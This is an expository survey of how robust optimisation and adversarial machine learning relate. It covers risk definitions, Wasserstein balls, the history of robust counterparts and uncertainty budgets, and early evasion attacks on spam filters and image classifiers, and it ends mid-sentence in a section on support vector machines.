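# Robust optimisation and adversarial machine learning: two research communities and the theory they share

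## Standard risk, adversarial risk and robust risk

Robust optimisation is a branch of operations research, the mathematics of planning and decision-making. It seeks decisions that hold up when the data behind them are uncertain, such as a stock order when demand may change or a portfolio when future returns are only estimates. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how trained models fail when someone tampers with their inputs, and of how to train models that fail less. It developed in computer security and in deep learning, where researchers found in 2013 that an image classifier may change its answer after a change to the picture too small for a person to notice. Both fields prepare for a worst case, and researchers in each have recognised the connection. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) traces the robust training of models back to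 the older field of robust optimisation. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, write that robust optimisation underlies adversarial training, the practice of training a model on inputs altered to raise its loss. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey written by optimisation researchers, list adversarial training among related subjects.

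How close the relation is depends on which worst case each community has in mind, so the definitions have to come first.

### Three ways to average a loss

Take a model with parameters $\theta$ and a data point $z=(x,y)$, where $x$ is the input (say, an image) and $y$ the correct label. The loss $\ell(\theta;z)$ is a number that is large when the model does badly on $z$. It may be the squared error of a prediction, or simply 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Write $P$ for the distribution that the data come from. The standard risk is the average loss with no opponent present:

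$$R_{\text{std}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big].$$

In practice $P$ is unknown, so ordinary training replaces it with the empirical distribution, which puts weight $1/n$ on each of the $n$ training samples, and minimises the average loss over them.

The adversarial risk adds an opponent with a budget $\varepsilon$, who may move each input by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ but may not touch the label:

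$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta;\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;(x',y))\Big].$$

For each data point, the formula finds the highest loss (the supremum, or "sup") over all inputs within $\varepsilon$ of that point, then averages these losses over the data points. The choice of distance $\|\cdot\|$ is part of the threat model, which states what an attacker may change and by how much. For images, a common choice is the largest change to any single pixel value.

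Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, point out that the inner supremum in this formula can be so irregular as a function of $x$ that its average does not exist, and that a real attacker might also choose moves at random. They therefore define the attacker as a random rule for moving points that, with probability one, moves them no farther than $\varepsilon$. The simpler formula is enough for well-behaved losses.

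Classical robust optimisation defines an uncertainty set, which contains all the values that the unknown data might take, and picks the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over that set, without any averaging. Kuhn and colleagues note that this can be too cautious for practical use, since the worst value determines the choice however unlikely it is. Adversarial risk is a milder criterion that takes the worst-case loss within a small uncertainty set around each data point and then averages these losses.

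Distributionally robust optimisation deals with the same complaint in another way. Its uncertainty set contains whole distributions, and the robust risk is the largest average loss over that set, here called $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big].$$

The supremum and the average have changed places. Adversarial risk is an average of worst cases, while robust risk is the worst of many averages. (Kuhn and colleagues reserve "uncertainty set" for sets of data values and say "ambiguity set" for sets of distributions; "uncertainty set" will cover both below.)

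### Distances between distributions

The robust risk depends on the choice of $\mathcal{Q}$. Early work in the field used all distributions with a given mean and variance, but very different distributions can share both, so such a set always contains some that a planner with plenty of data could safely rule out. Later work used a ball containing all distributions within some radius of $P$ or of the empirical distribution. Defining a ball requires a distance between distributions, and the Wasserstein distance matters most for the link with adversarial learning.

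Picture a distribution as heaps of sand. A transport plan $\pi$ states how much sand goes from each place $z$ to each place $z'$ so that the heaps of $P$ become the heaps of $Q$. For a finite order $p\ge 1$, the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[\|z-z'\|^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At order 1 the cost is the average distance that the mass travels. At order 2 it is the root of the average squared distance, which makes one long trip dearer than several short ones of the same total length. At order infinity the formula becomes

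$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\|z-z'\|,$$

where "ess sup" (essential supremum) is the longest trip in the plan, ignoring trips that carry no mass. Kuhn and colleagues stress that the amount of mass making the longest trip is then irrelevant. A grain counts as much as a truckload.

If a distribution has half its mass at 0 and half at 3, and the half at 0 moves to −1, the order-1 distance between the old and new distributions is 0.5, because half the mass travels one unit. The order-2 distance is the square root of 0.5, about 0.71, and the order-infinity distance is 1. The distance never falls as the order rises, so a ball of fixed radius holds fewer distributions at higher orders, which weakens the opponent who chooses from it.

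Sinha and colleagues compare the Wasserstein ball with balls built from divergences, measures of mismatch such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Divergence balls work well when the set of possible data points is fixed. Transport is useful because a Wasserstein ball also contains distributions on points absent from the original data, such as doctored images. To prevent the opponent from changing labels, Sinha and colleagues set the transport cost of doing so to infinity, as other authors do.

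The last definition is the Lipschitz constant of a function $f$, the largest rate at which it can change per unit of distance:

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)=\sup_{z\neq z'}\frac{|f(z)-f(z')|}{\|z-z'\|}.$$

If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the data, moving the probability mass by an average distance $r$ raises the average loss by at most $rL$.

### The names that authors swap

The terms above are not standard, so a reader moving between papers can easily be misled. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, use "robust risk" for the average of per-point worst cases, which is defined above as adversarial risk. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) does the reverse, using "adversarial risk" for the worst case over a Wasserstein ball. Pydi and Jog carefully distinguish the "data perturbing" opponent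 from the "distribution perturbing" one, but call the best achievable value against either "optimal adversarial risk or optimal robust risk".

The terminology was still inconsistent in September 2026. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) used "robust risk" for the worst case over a Wasserstein ball. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, used "the adversarial risk" for a closely related quantity, in which the opponent may choose any distribution but incurs a penalty that grows with the squared order-2 distance. It classified the per-point problem as "robust optimization".

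The rest of this report uses "adversarial risk" for the average of the worst loss at each point and "robust risk" for the worst average loss over a set of distributions, even where a source uses different terms. This is close to the vocabulary of *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues, 2018), which uses the term "distributionally robust risk" for robust risk.

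### One example, three numbers

Suppose each data point is a single number $x$ and the loss is $\max(0,\,1-x)$, the hinge loss used in support vector machines. The loss is zero when $x$ is at least 1 and grows by one for every unit that $x$ falls below 1. The data are the two points 0 and 3, each with weight one half, and the budget is 0.5.

With no opponent, the point 0 has loss 1 and the point 3 has loss 0. The standard risk is 0.5.

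For the adversarial risk, the opponent may move each point by up to 0.5. It moves 0 to −0.5, where the loss is 1.5. Moving 3 to 2.5 leaves the loss at zero, so the average is 0.75. Half of the opponent's total allowance therefore has no effect, and it cannot be transferred to the other point.

The order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.5 limits only the average distance moved, so the opponent can leave the point 3 alone and move the point 0 by a full unit, to −1. Half the mass moves one unit, which makes the average distance exactly 0.5. The loss at −1 is 2, and the average loss is 1.0. No other distribution in the ball has a higher average loss, because the loss has Lipschitz constant 1 and an average move of 0.5 can therefore add at most 0.5 to the standard risk. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, prove more generally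 that for a convex loss, robust risk in such a ball equals standard risk plus the radius times the Lipschitz constant, which here is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.

The same calculation works at the other orders.

| Opponent, with budget 0.5 | How far the point 0 moves | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fixed limit for each point | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Wasserstein ball, order infinity | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Wasserstein ball, order 2 | about 0.71 | about 0.85 |
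| Wasserstein ball, order 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Adversarial risk limits how far each point can move, whereas robust risk limits only the average distance. When the Wasserstein distance has order infinity, the limit applies to the largest distance and therefore to every point. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that the two risks are then equal for any continuous loss.

The 2020 paper by Cranko and colleagues has a neat way of putting both opponents into one formula. Let the opponent choose a separate radius $g(z)$ for each data point, on condition that the average of $g$ is at most $r$, and then take the worst loss within each radius. If $g$ has to equal $r$ everywhere, the result is the adversarial risk. If $g$ may vary, the result never exceeds the order-1 robust risk, and the two are equal when the distribution puts no lump of mass on any single point and the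 loss is continuous on a compact (closed and bounded, in ordinary space) set that holds the data. The example has two lumps and so falls outside that condition, but the choice $g(0)=1$, $g(3)=0$ reaches 1.0 anyway. Stefansson and colleagues find a similar structure in linear regression with squared error, for all orders from 2 to infinity. There each of the $n$ samples has its own budget $t_i$, and the only constraint is

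$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}t_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le\delta,$$

with $\delta$ the radius of the ball.

A limit on the average change still allows a few very large changes. The order-1 opponent in the example could move one hundredth of the total mass from 0 to −50 and leave the rest in place. The average distance moved is again 0.5, and the average loss is again 1.0. This poorly describes an attacker who must keep each change invisible, because a move of 50 units would be easy to notice. It better suits a planner who worries that the population behind the data may change, with a few cases turning out very different from anything in the sample. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues draw a similar distinction, saying that the per-point problem covers local changes to the data but does not protect against global shifts in the distribution.

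The robust risk also depends on the loss function. If the hinge loss is squared, moving one hundredth of the probability mass, as before, raises the average loss from 0.5 to 26.5, and moving smaller fractions further raises it without limit. Stefansson and colleagues exclude orders below 2 because squared error then grows faster than the transport cost, which makes the robust risk infinite.

### What "converged" could mean

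The two communities have converged in the sense that both minimise a maximum, but this is a very weak sense, as plenty of robust control theory has the same form. A shared formulation should mean that both write down the same problem, with the same opponent and the same budget rule, since the budget rule alone accounts for the gap between 0.75 and 1.0.

Shared theorems would be a stronger sign, but a result proved for one kind of risk may hold for the other only under certain conditions. Many of the cleanest results need a loss that is convex in the data, and the loss of a neural network generally is not. For nonconvex losses, the equality of Cranko and colleagues weakens to an upper bound on the robust risk.

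Two groups could also agree on the problem and the theorems but compute their answers differently. Optimisation researchers prefer to rewrite a worst-case problem as a finite convex program, for which a solver can find the true optimum. People who train neural networks mostly search for bad inputs by following the gradient of the loss, with no guarantee of finding the worst one. Convergence on algorithms would mean that one group regularly uses methods from the other.

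Another kind of link is mutual reading, which means that the researchers cite each other, write papers together and know each other's results. It can be independent of all the other links. Two groups may prove the same theorem without knowing of each other's work, or cite each other as a courtesy for years while working on different problems. Reference lists and author lists are evidence of mutual reading, but shared formulas are not.

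## How the two fields developed separately, from the 1950s to 2014

Both fields use a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in papers of 1939 and 1945 and a book of 1950. Wald's maximin rule (called minimax when the quantity is a loss) judges each decision by its worst possible result and picks the decision whose worst result is least bad. The rule has the form of a game in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. The second player is imaginary, a device for guarding against whatever the first does not know. Wald's 1945 paper applied the rule to statistical procedures. The average loss of a procedure, which Wald called its risk, depends on the unknown distribution of the data. Minimising the maximum of this risk therefore already meant minimising a robust risk, with a family of candidate distributions as the uncertainty set.

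### Scarf's inventory problem

A retailer has to buy stock before learning how much customers will want, and loses money on both unsold units and missed sales. A retailer who knows the distribution of demand can compute the best order directly, but Herbert Scarf wanted a rule for one who knows only its mean and variance. *Distributionally Robust Newsvendor on a Metric* (2024) cites Scarf's paper, *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, as a 1957 RAND Corporation report, while Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, cite the version in a 1958 collected volume. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Scarf is commonly credited with founding distributionally robust optimisation. That makes the distributional branch older than the classical version, which uses a plain set of data values and dates from 1973.

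The solution is short enough to derive here. Suppose the retailer pays $c$ per unit, sells at $p$ and gets nothing for leftovers. Let $\eta=1-c/p$ be the profit margin, $d$ the demand, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ its mean and standard deviation. As Das and colleagues write the problem, the retailer chooses the order $q$ to minimise

$$(1-\eta)\,q+\sup_{F}\ \mathbb{E}_F\big[\max(0,\,d-q)\big],$$

where $F$ ranges over all distributions with that mean and variance. The second term is the worst average shortage. Any shortage equals half of $|d-q|$ plus half of $d-q$, and the average of $|d-q|$ cannot exceed the root of the average of $(d-q)^2$, which is $\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}$ whatever the distribution. The worst average shortage is therefore

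$$\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}-(q-\mu)\Big).$$

A distribution reaches this value when all its weight sits on two points, equally far above and below $q$. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the order

$$q^*=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\cdot\frac{2\eta-1}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}}.$$

For small orders, the lower of the two points would be a negative demand, so that case needs separate treatment. A retailer with a thin enough margin should order nothing.

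Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006), in *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information*, work through an example with separate charges for leftovers and shortages, which change $\eta$ but not the form of Scarf's rule. Demand has mean 900 and standard deviation 122. Each unit costs 1 to order, 10.10 if it is left over and 15.20 if it is short. Scarf's rule gives an order of 915. A retailer who knew that demand was normal would order 919, and one who knew that it was log-normal would order 911. The distribution that hurts the retailer most is an implausible one, in which demand is about 792 with probability 0.56 and about 1,038 with probability 0.44.

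Critics object that an approach built on this two-point distribution guards against implausible cases and may do badly in likely ones. Das and colleagues reply that the order matters to the retailer, not the distribution used to derive it. They point out that the same order is optimal for a smoother demand distribution, a censored version of Student's t, whose heavy upper tail gives it infinite variance. Scarf's order is close to the usual answers at moderate margins but much larger at very high ones. They also note that the worst distribution changes with $q$, which they describe as the "power" of the adversary. This adversary is figurative, since customers do not see the retailer's order before deciding how much to buy.

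### Soyster's inexact linear programmes

A linear programme chooses quantities $x_1,\dots,x_n$, such as how much to make of each product, to maximise a linear profit within linear limits on labour, machine time and other resources. The planner must supply a coefficient for the amount of each resource that one unit of each product uses. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, replaced the fixed list of coefficients for each product with a convex set of possible lists. A plan is then feasible only if it stays within the limits for every combination of lists from those sets.

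Because each product has its own set, all the products can need their maximum at the same time. With a simple upper limit on each resource, Soyster's problem becomes an ordinary linear programme with every coefficient at its worst value. Suppose a factory makes one unit of each of 100 products, and each unit should need 1 hour of machine time but may need up to 0.3 hours more or less. The factory has to reserve 130 hours, even though a total near 130 is almost impossible if the errors are independent, because most of them will cancel.

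Kuhn and colleagues describe "an extended period of neglect" after Soyster's note, lasting until the late 1990s. *Constraint Qualifications for Inexact Linear Programs*, a 1979 note in the same journal, used two examples to show that Soyster's duality results do not hold in general and gave a condition under which they do. Follow-up papers also appeared in 1976 and 1982, so some optimisation researchers exaggerate when they say the idea was completely ignored for two decades. The excessive caution of Soyster's approach probably explains only part of the neglect. Less cautious uncertainty sets tend to produce curved constraints, and efficient methods for broad classes of curved convex problems arrived only with work such as Nesterov and Nemirovskii's in 1994.

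### The robust counterpart

Arkadi Nemirovski then worked with Aharon Ben-Tal on optimisation with uncertain data. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) considers problems whose constraints must hold for every value of the data in an uncertainty set. The data may be unknown because they concern the future, as with the loads on a bridge, or because nobody can measure them exactly. Even with perfect data, a workshop will not cut a part to precisely the computed size, which has the same effect as an error in the data. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski have engineering in mind, where acceptable average performance is not enough because breaking a constraint may cause an explosion or a collapse.

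They called the resulting worst-case problem the robust counterpart, and also required that a computer be able to solve it efficiently. This requirement seems hard to meet because the counterpart has one constraint for each possible value of the data, and so usually infinitely many. The example of a single linear constraint shows how these can be replaced by one.

Let the constraint be $a^\top x\le b$, where $x$ is the production plan, $a$ the hours needed per unit and $b$ the hours available. Suppose that $a=\bar a+u$, where $\bar a$ is the estimate and the error $u$ lies in the ellipsoid

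$$u^\top V^{-1}u\le\theta^2.$$

Here $V$ is the covariance matrix of the errors, which records their sizes and how they move together, and $\theta$ is a safety factor. The constraint holds for every $u$ in the ellipsoid exactly when it holds for the $u$ that makes $u^\top x$ largest. To find it, write $u=V^{1/2}w$, so that the ellipsoid becomes a ball in which $w$ has length at most $\theta$. Then $u^\top x=w^\top V^{1/2}x$, which is largest when $w$ points in the same direction as $V^{1/2}x$, and its value is then $\theta$ times the length of that vector. The robust counterpart is

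$$\bar a^\top x+\theta\sqrt{x^\top V x}\ \le\ b.$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the total hours, so the factory plans for expected use plus $\theta$ standard deviations. If the 100 products have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 hours each, the total has a standard deviation of 1 hour. With $\theta=3$, a common rule in engineering, the factory reserves 103 hours instead of 130. The constraint is now conic quadratic instead of linear, but interior-point solvers can still handle it efficiently.

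The paper's best-known illustration is a truss, a frame of thin bars that carries a load. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski first computed the frame that best withstands one given force, and scaled its compliance (the energy the frame stores as it bends; lower is better) to 1. A different force, a tenth as large, raised the compliance more than 3,000-fold. For the robust design, they treated the load as uncertain data in 20 dimensions, two for each of the ten free joints. Their uncertainty set was the smallest ellipsoid centred at the origin that contained the main force and every force up to a tenth of its size. The new frame had a compliance of 1.0024 under the main force and at most 1.003 under the small ones. The robust design performed almost as well under the main force because the problem had many nearly optimal designs and the ordinary optimum was unusually fragile.

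Not every robust problem is tractable. When the uncertainty set is an ellipsoid, the robust version of a linear programme is a conic quadratic programme. The robust version of a convex programme with quadratic constraints is a semidefinite programme, a harder class in which the unknowns form a matrix, but solvers can still handle it. If the uncertainty set is instead a general intersection of ellipsoids, the robust version of the quadratic problem is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. The uncertainty sets in this literature therefore reflect what solvers can handle as well as what planners believe about the data.

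Two groups seem to have developed the robust counterpart independently and within about a year of each other, so it is hard to say which came first. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski write that their approach "seems to be new" in mathematical programming, while acknowledging that robust control already used the same notion of a feasible solution. They had announced the general scheme in a 1997 paper on trusses. While writing the longer paper, they learned that Laurent El Ghaoui, Hervé Lebret and François Oustry had also developed the robust counterpart, in 1996 papers that dealt mainly with semidefinite programmes. El Ghaoui and Lebret's best-known result, published in a journal in 1997, concerns fitting a linear model by least squares when the whole data matrix may contain errors. They showed that the worst-case error of the fit equals the ordinary error plus a term that grows with the size of the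 coefficients.

### A budget of uncertainty

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim wanted to be less cautious than Soyster without giving up linear programmes. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004) they let each coefficient $a_j$ deviate from its estimate by at most $d_j$, but assumed that only $\Gamma$ of them reach their worst values together. The number $\Gamma$ is the budget of uncertainty. When it is a whole number, the constraint becomes

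$$\sum_{j}\bar a_jx_j+\max_{|S|\le\Gamma}\ \sum_{j\in S}d_j|x_j|\ \le\ b,$$

where $S$ is the set of coefficients that go wrong. A budget of zero gives back the original constraint, and a budget equal to the number of coefficients gives Soyster's.

The maximum is over a vast number of sets $S$, but it is also the optimal value of a small linear programme. The dual of that programme, a companion minimisation problem with the same optimal value, minimises $\Gamma\lambda+\sum_j p_j$ over nonnegative $\lambda$ and $p_j$ that satisfy $\lambda+p_j\ge d_j|x_j|$ for each $j$. Replacing the maximum with this expression leaves only linear constraints. The planner doesn't need to carry out the minimisation separately, because if any values of $\lambda$ and $p_j$ satisfy the new constraints, the values that minimise the expression do too. The same replacement works when some quantities must be whole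 numbers, as in scheduling, where curved constraints are harder to handle.

Bertsimas and Sim also bounded the probability of breaking the constraint if more than $\Gamma$ coefficients deviate. For $n$ independent errors with symmetric distributions, this probability is at most $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$. In the factory, a budget of 30 coefficients out of 100 gives a bound of about 1.1%.

| Uncertainty set for the factory's 100 coefficients | Hours to reserve | Kind of problem |
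|---|---|---|
| None: the estimates are exact | 100 | Linear |
| All coefficients at their worst together (Soyster) | 130 | Linear |
| Ellipsoid, three standard deviations | 103 | Conic quadratic |
| At most 30 coefficients at their worst | 109 | Linear |

The ellipsoid looks best here partly because it uses more information. It relies on a standard deviation of 0.1 hours, while the bound for the budget needs only the limit of 0.3 hours, symmetry and independence.

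The distributional branch developed more slowly. Kuhn and colleagues trace its modern form to work from 2002 to 2010 on distributions with partly known moments. They credit a 2013 paper by Ben-Tal, Dick den Hertog and others, and a 2016 paper, with introducing balls around an observed distribution. The early papers on such balls assumed a finite list of possible data values, which excluded new points such as altered images. So in 2013 even the newest part of this theory did not yet fit the problem that deep-learning researchers were about to find.

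### Spam filters and their opponents

Adversarial learning began with human opponents. In *Adversarial classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume that the process generating the data is unaffected by the analysis. Spammers and fraudsters break this assumption because they adapt to avoid detection. A new spam filter worked well at first but got worse as senders learned what it blocked, and the only remedy at the time was to keep rebuilding it by hand.

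Dalvi and colleagues treated filtering as a game in which the sender loses utility with each change to a message and gains utility if the message gets through. They computed the sender's best strategy against an ordinary filter, then built the filter that does best against that strategy. In their spam experiments, this filter could greatly outperform one trained in the standard way. The game differs from Wald's rule because the sender maximises its own utility rather than the filter's loss. The sender therefore makes whichever change gets the message through with the least loss of utility, or gives up if every such change would lose too much.

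Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek objected a year later that the sender in this game knows the filter perfectly, which real senders rarely do. The problem that Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, posed instead was how an attacker can learn enough about a classifier to get past it. Their attacker has a message $x^a$ that it would like to send, and the cost of sending $x$ in its place is

$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|,$$

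where $a_i$ is the price of changing feature $i$ by one unit. The attacker submits test messages, sees which ones the filter blocks, and looks for a message that passes at close to the lowest cost. Lowd and Meek gave efficient algorithms for linear classifiers and tried them on real spam data. The attack itself had become the object of study, with no new defence attached.

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), the security researchers Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson and colleagues classified attacks by what the attacker can influence and wants to achieve. Some attackers corrupt the training data, while others only probe the trained model. An attacker may want to get something harmful past the system, or to cause so many false alarms that its owner switches it off. The attack may target one particular input or any input. The threat models in later papers developed from this classification.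 By 2011 the field was called "adversarial machine learning", and its researchers still described it as emerging.

### From gradient attacks to deep networks

Up to this point most attacks had exploited some special feature of the classifier, such as linearity. Battista Biggio and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), gave a general recipe. Many classifiers compute a score $g(x)$ and call an input malicious when the score is positive. Starting from a malicious input $x_0$, the attacker tries to solve

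$$\min_{x}\ g(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x_0)\le d_{\max},$$

where $d$ is a distance and $d_{\max}$ the largest change that the attacker can afford. The method follows the gradient of $g$ downhill, one small step at a time, and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the permitted region. Biggio and colleagues added a term that draws the input towards regions where harmless examples are common, because a low score in an empty region can lead the search to a dead end.

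In 2013, Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines and small neural networks that detected malicious PDF files. The attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove them, since removal might stop the malicious code from working. They also considered an attacker who cannot see the classifier and instead trains a substitute on similar data, then designs the attack against the substitute.

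A few months later, in December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues released *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which brought the subject to deep learning. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they searched for a small change $r$ by minimising

$$c\,\|r\|+\ell\big(\theta;(x+r,\,l)\big),$$

while keeping all pixel values within their legal range. The loss here is measured against the wrong label, so lowering it pushes the network towards the mistake, and $c$ sets how much the size of the change matters. The networks in the study were accurate image classifiers, yet the search kept finding changes too small to see that altered the answer. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some with a different design and some that had learned from different training images.

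Biggio and colleagues therefore published gradient attacks first, on neural networks as well as on simpler models, and Dalvi and colleagues had studied deliberate evasion nine years before that. Szegedy and colleagues discovered that state-of-the-art vision models fail under changes that a person cannot notice, and that the failures carry over between models. Nobody had set out to attack these models. The result surprised even people with no interest in security, because it cast doubt on what the networks had learned.

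Szegedy and colleagues also asked how sensitive a network could possibly be. A deep network is a chain of layers, and if layer $k$ has Lipschitz constant $L_k$, then for the whole network $f$

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\le L_1L_2\cdots L_K.$$

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2014) calculated the most that each layer of a well-known image classifier could amplify a change to its input, and found that instability could begin in the first layer. Multiplying these factors gives an upper limit for the whole network. A small limit would have ruled out large effects from small changes, but a large one does not prove that adversarial examples exist, because the layers may never all amplify the same change by the maximum amount. The paper suggested penalising the factors during training. This analysis was a small part of the paper, but it is the part closest to optimisation theory because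 it concerns a guarantee over all possible changes.

### Different starting points

The truss of 1998 and the image classifiers of 2013 failed in much the same way. Both had been optimised and performed very well on the data they were designed for, but broke down under a small change in an unfavourable direction. The truss's designers could fix the problem by solving a slightly larger convex problem, and could then prove that no load in the uncertainty set would make the truss fail. No comparable method was available for deep networks, because their loss is not convex.

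In robust optimisation, solving the robust counterpart gives a guarantee that holds as long as the real data stay within the uncertainty set. In adversarial machine learning, a successful attack proves that a model can fail, but an unsuccessful one proves very little, because a better attack might succeed. Optimisation researchers therefore counted finding a new class of problems with a tractable counterpart as progress. In the security papers, progress often meant a new attack, or a version of an existing attack that required less knowledge of the target.

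The two fields also chose their sets of permitted changes for different reasons. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski used an ellipsoid because it described the likely errors of measurement and forecasting and because solvers could handle it. A set that is too large wastes money, and the planner can use past data to make it smaller. Past data are a poor guide to what a spammer will do, because spammers change tactics in response to the filter. Biggio and colleagues instead based their limits on how an attacker could change a file without breaking it, and the work on images based them on what people can see.

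The founders of the two fields also published in different places. In robust optimisation, Soyster, and later Bertsimas and Sim, published in *Operations Research*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski in *Mathematics of Operations Research*, and El Ghaoui and Lebret in a journal of applied mathematics. In adversarial machine learning, Dalvi and colleagues presented at the KDD conference on data mining in 2004, and Lowd and Meek did so in 2005. Barreno and colleagues presented at a computer-security symposium, and Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues at machine-learning conferences. No author appears in both groups, although some optimisation researchers worked on classification, most notably on robust support vector machines.

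For a linear filter, however, both sides were already doing the same calculation. Suppose the filter blocks a message when a weighted sum of its features, with weights $w_i$, exceeds a threshold. Under Lowd and Meek's cost, an attacker who can change features freely does best to spend everything on the one feature with the largest ratio $|w_i|/a_i$. With a budget $\rho$, the attacker can lower the score by

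$$\max_{\sum_i a_i|u_i|\le\rho}\ w^\top u=\rho\,\max_i\frac{|w_i|}{a_i}.$$

In robust optimisation terms, the left-hand side is the inner problem of a robust counterpart, with $w$ in place of the production plan, and the right-hand side is the safety margin that the constraint needs.

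## Linear models, where the two theories coincide

The calculation for a linear filter extends to any linear model and to other measures of distance. If the weights are $w$ and an opponent may change the input by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, the output can move by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ in either direction, where $\|w\|_*$, the dual norm of the weights, is the most that a unit-size change of the input can alter the output. When distance means ordinary length, the dual norm is the length of $w$. When it means the largest change to any single feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, because the opponent can change every feature at once. Optimisation researchers already knew this result when they began to study classifiers.

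### Robust classifiers before 2008

El Ghaoui (2002), in *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*, a set of workshop slides, gave a new reading of the support vector machine, a popular method for separating two classes of data. Label the classes $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and call $y(w^\top x+b)$ the margin of a point. It is positive when the classifier is right. If some hyperplane separates the classes, the support vector machine solves

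$$\min_{w,b}\ \|w\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

El Ghaoui assumed that each data point could lie anywhere in a sphere of radius $\rho$ centred on its recorded position, and looked for the largest $\rho$ at which a hyperplane can still separate the spheres. A hyperplane separates them when every margin is at least $\rho\|w\|_2$. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by the same positive number does not move the hyperplane, so we can scale the smallest margin to 1, and the largest possible $\rho$ is then $1/\|w\|_2$. Maximising $\rho$ therefore means minimising $\|w\|_2$. On separable data, the support vector machine thus finds the largest per-point budget that allows zero adversarial error on the training set. With cubes in place of spheres, the problem becomes a linear programme that minimises the sum of the absolute weights.

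A second line of work started from the information that Scarf's retailer had. In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002) assumed that only the mean and covariance of each class are known, and minimised the largest probability of error over all distributions that fit them. This is a robust risk with the error rate as the loss. The guaranteed accuracy was often well below the accuracy achieved. In El Ghaoui's slides, the linear version guaranteed 84.4% accuracy on a breast cancer dataset and achieved 97.2% on test data, against 92.6% for a linear support vector machine. On a diabetes dataset it guaranteed 31.2% and achieved 73.8%. The slides also contain an early link to regularisation. If the covariance matrices may contain errors, the robust solution adds a multiple of the identity matrix to each, which statisticians were already doing for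 other reasons.

El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis returned to uncertainty about individual points in *Robust Classification with Interval Data*, which *Interval Data Classification under Partial Information* cites as a 2003 Berkeley technical report. With interval data, each feature has a lower and an upper limit, so each point may lie anywhere in a box. In 2006 Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis considered an opponent who deletes a limited number of features from each test example. Against a linear classifier, the opponent's best choice is to delete the features that contribute most to the right answer, and finding them is the same kind of problem as the inner maximum in Bertsimas and Sim's budget constraint. Operations research journals also published such work, including *Robust classification and regression using support vector machines* (2006) in the *European Journal of Operational Research*,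 which dealt with bounded perturbations of the training points.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) write in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that earlier researchers on robust classification had mostly added robustness to a classifier that already had a penalty on its weights, without trying to relate the two. Xu and colleagues left out the penalty and found that requiring robustness alone produces it.

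### The support vector machine theorem

Real data usually overlap, so no hyperplane gets every point right. The support vector machine then minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\big)+c\,\|w\|_*,$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Most software penalises the squared length of $w$, which gives the same solutions for a suitably changed $c$.) Learning theorists had justified the penalty as a limit on the complexity of the classifier. Xu and colleagues instead let an opponent move the $m$ training points by $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m$, with a single budget for all of them together. They proved that if no hyperplane separates the training data, then for every $w$ and $b$

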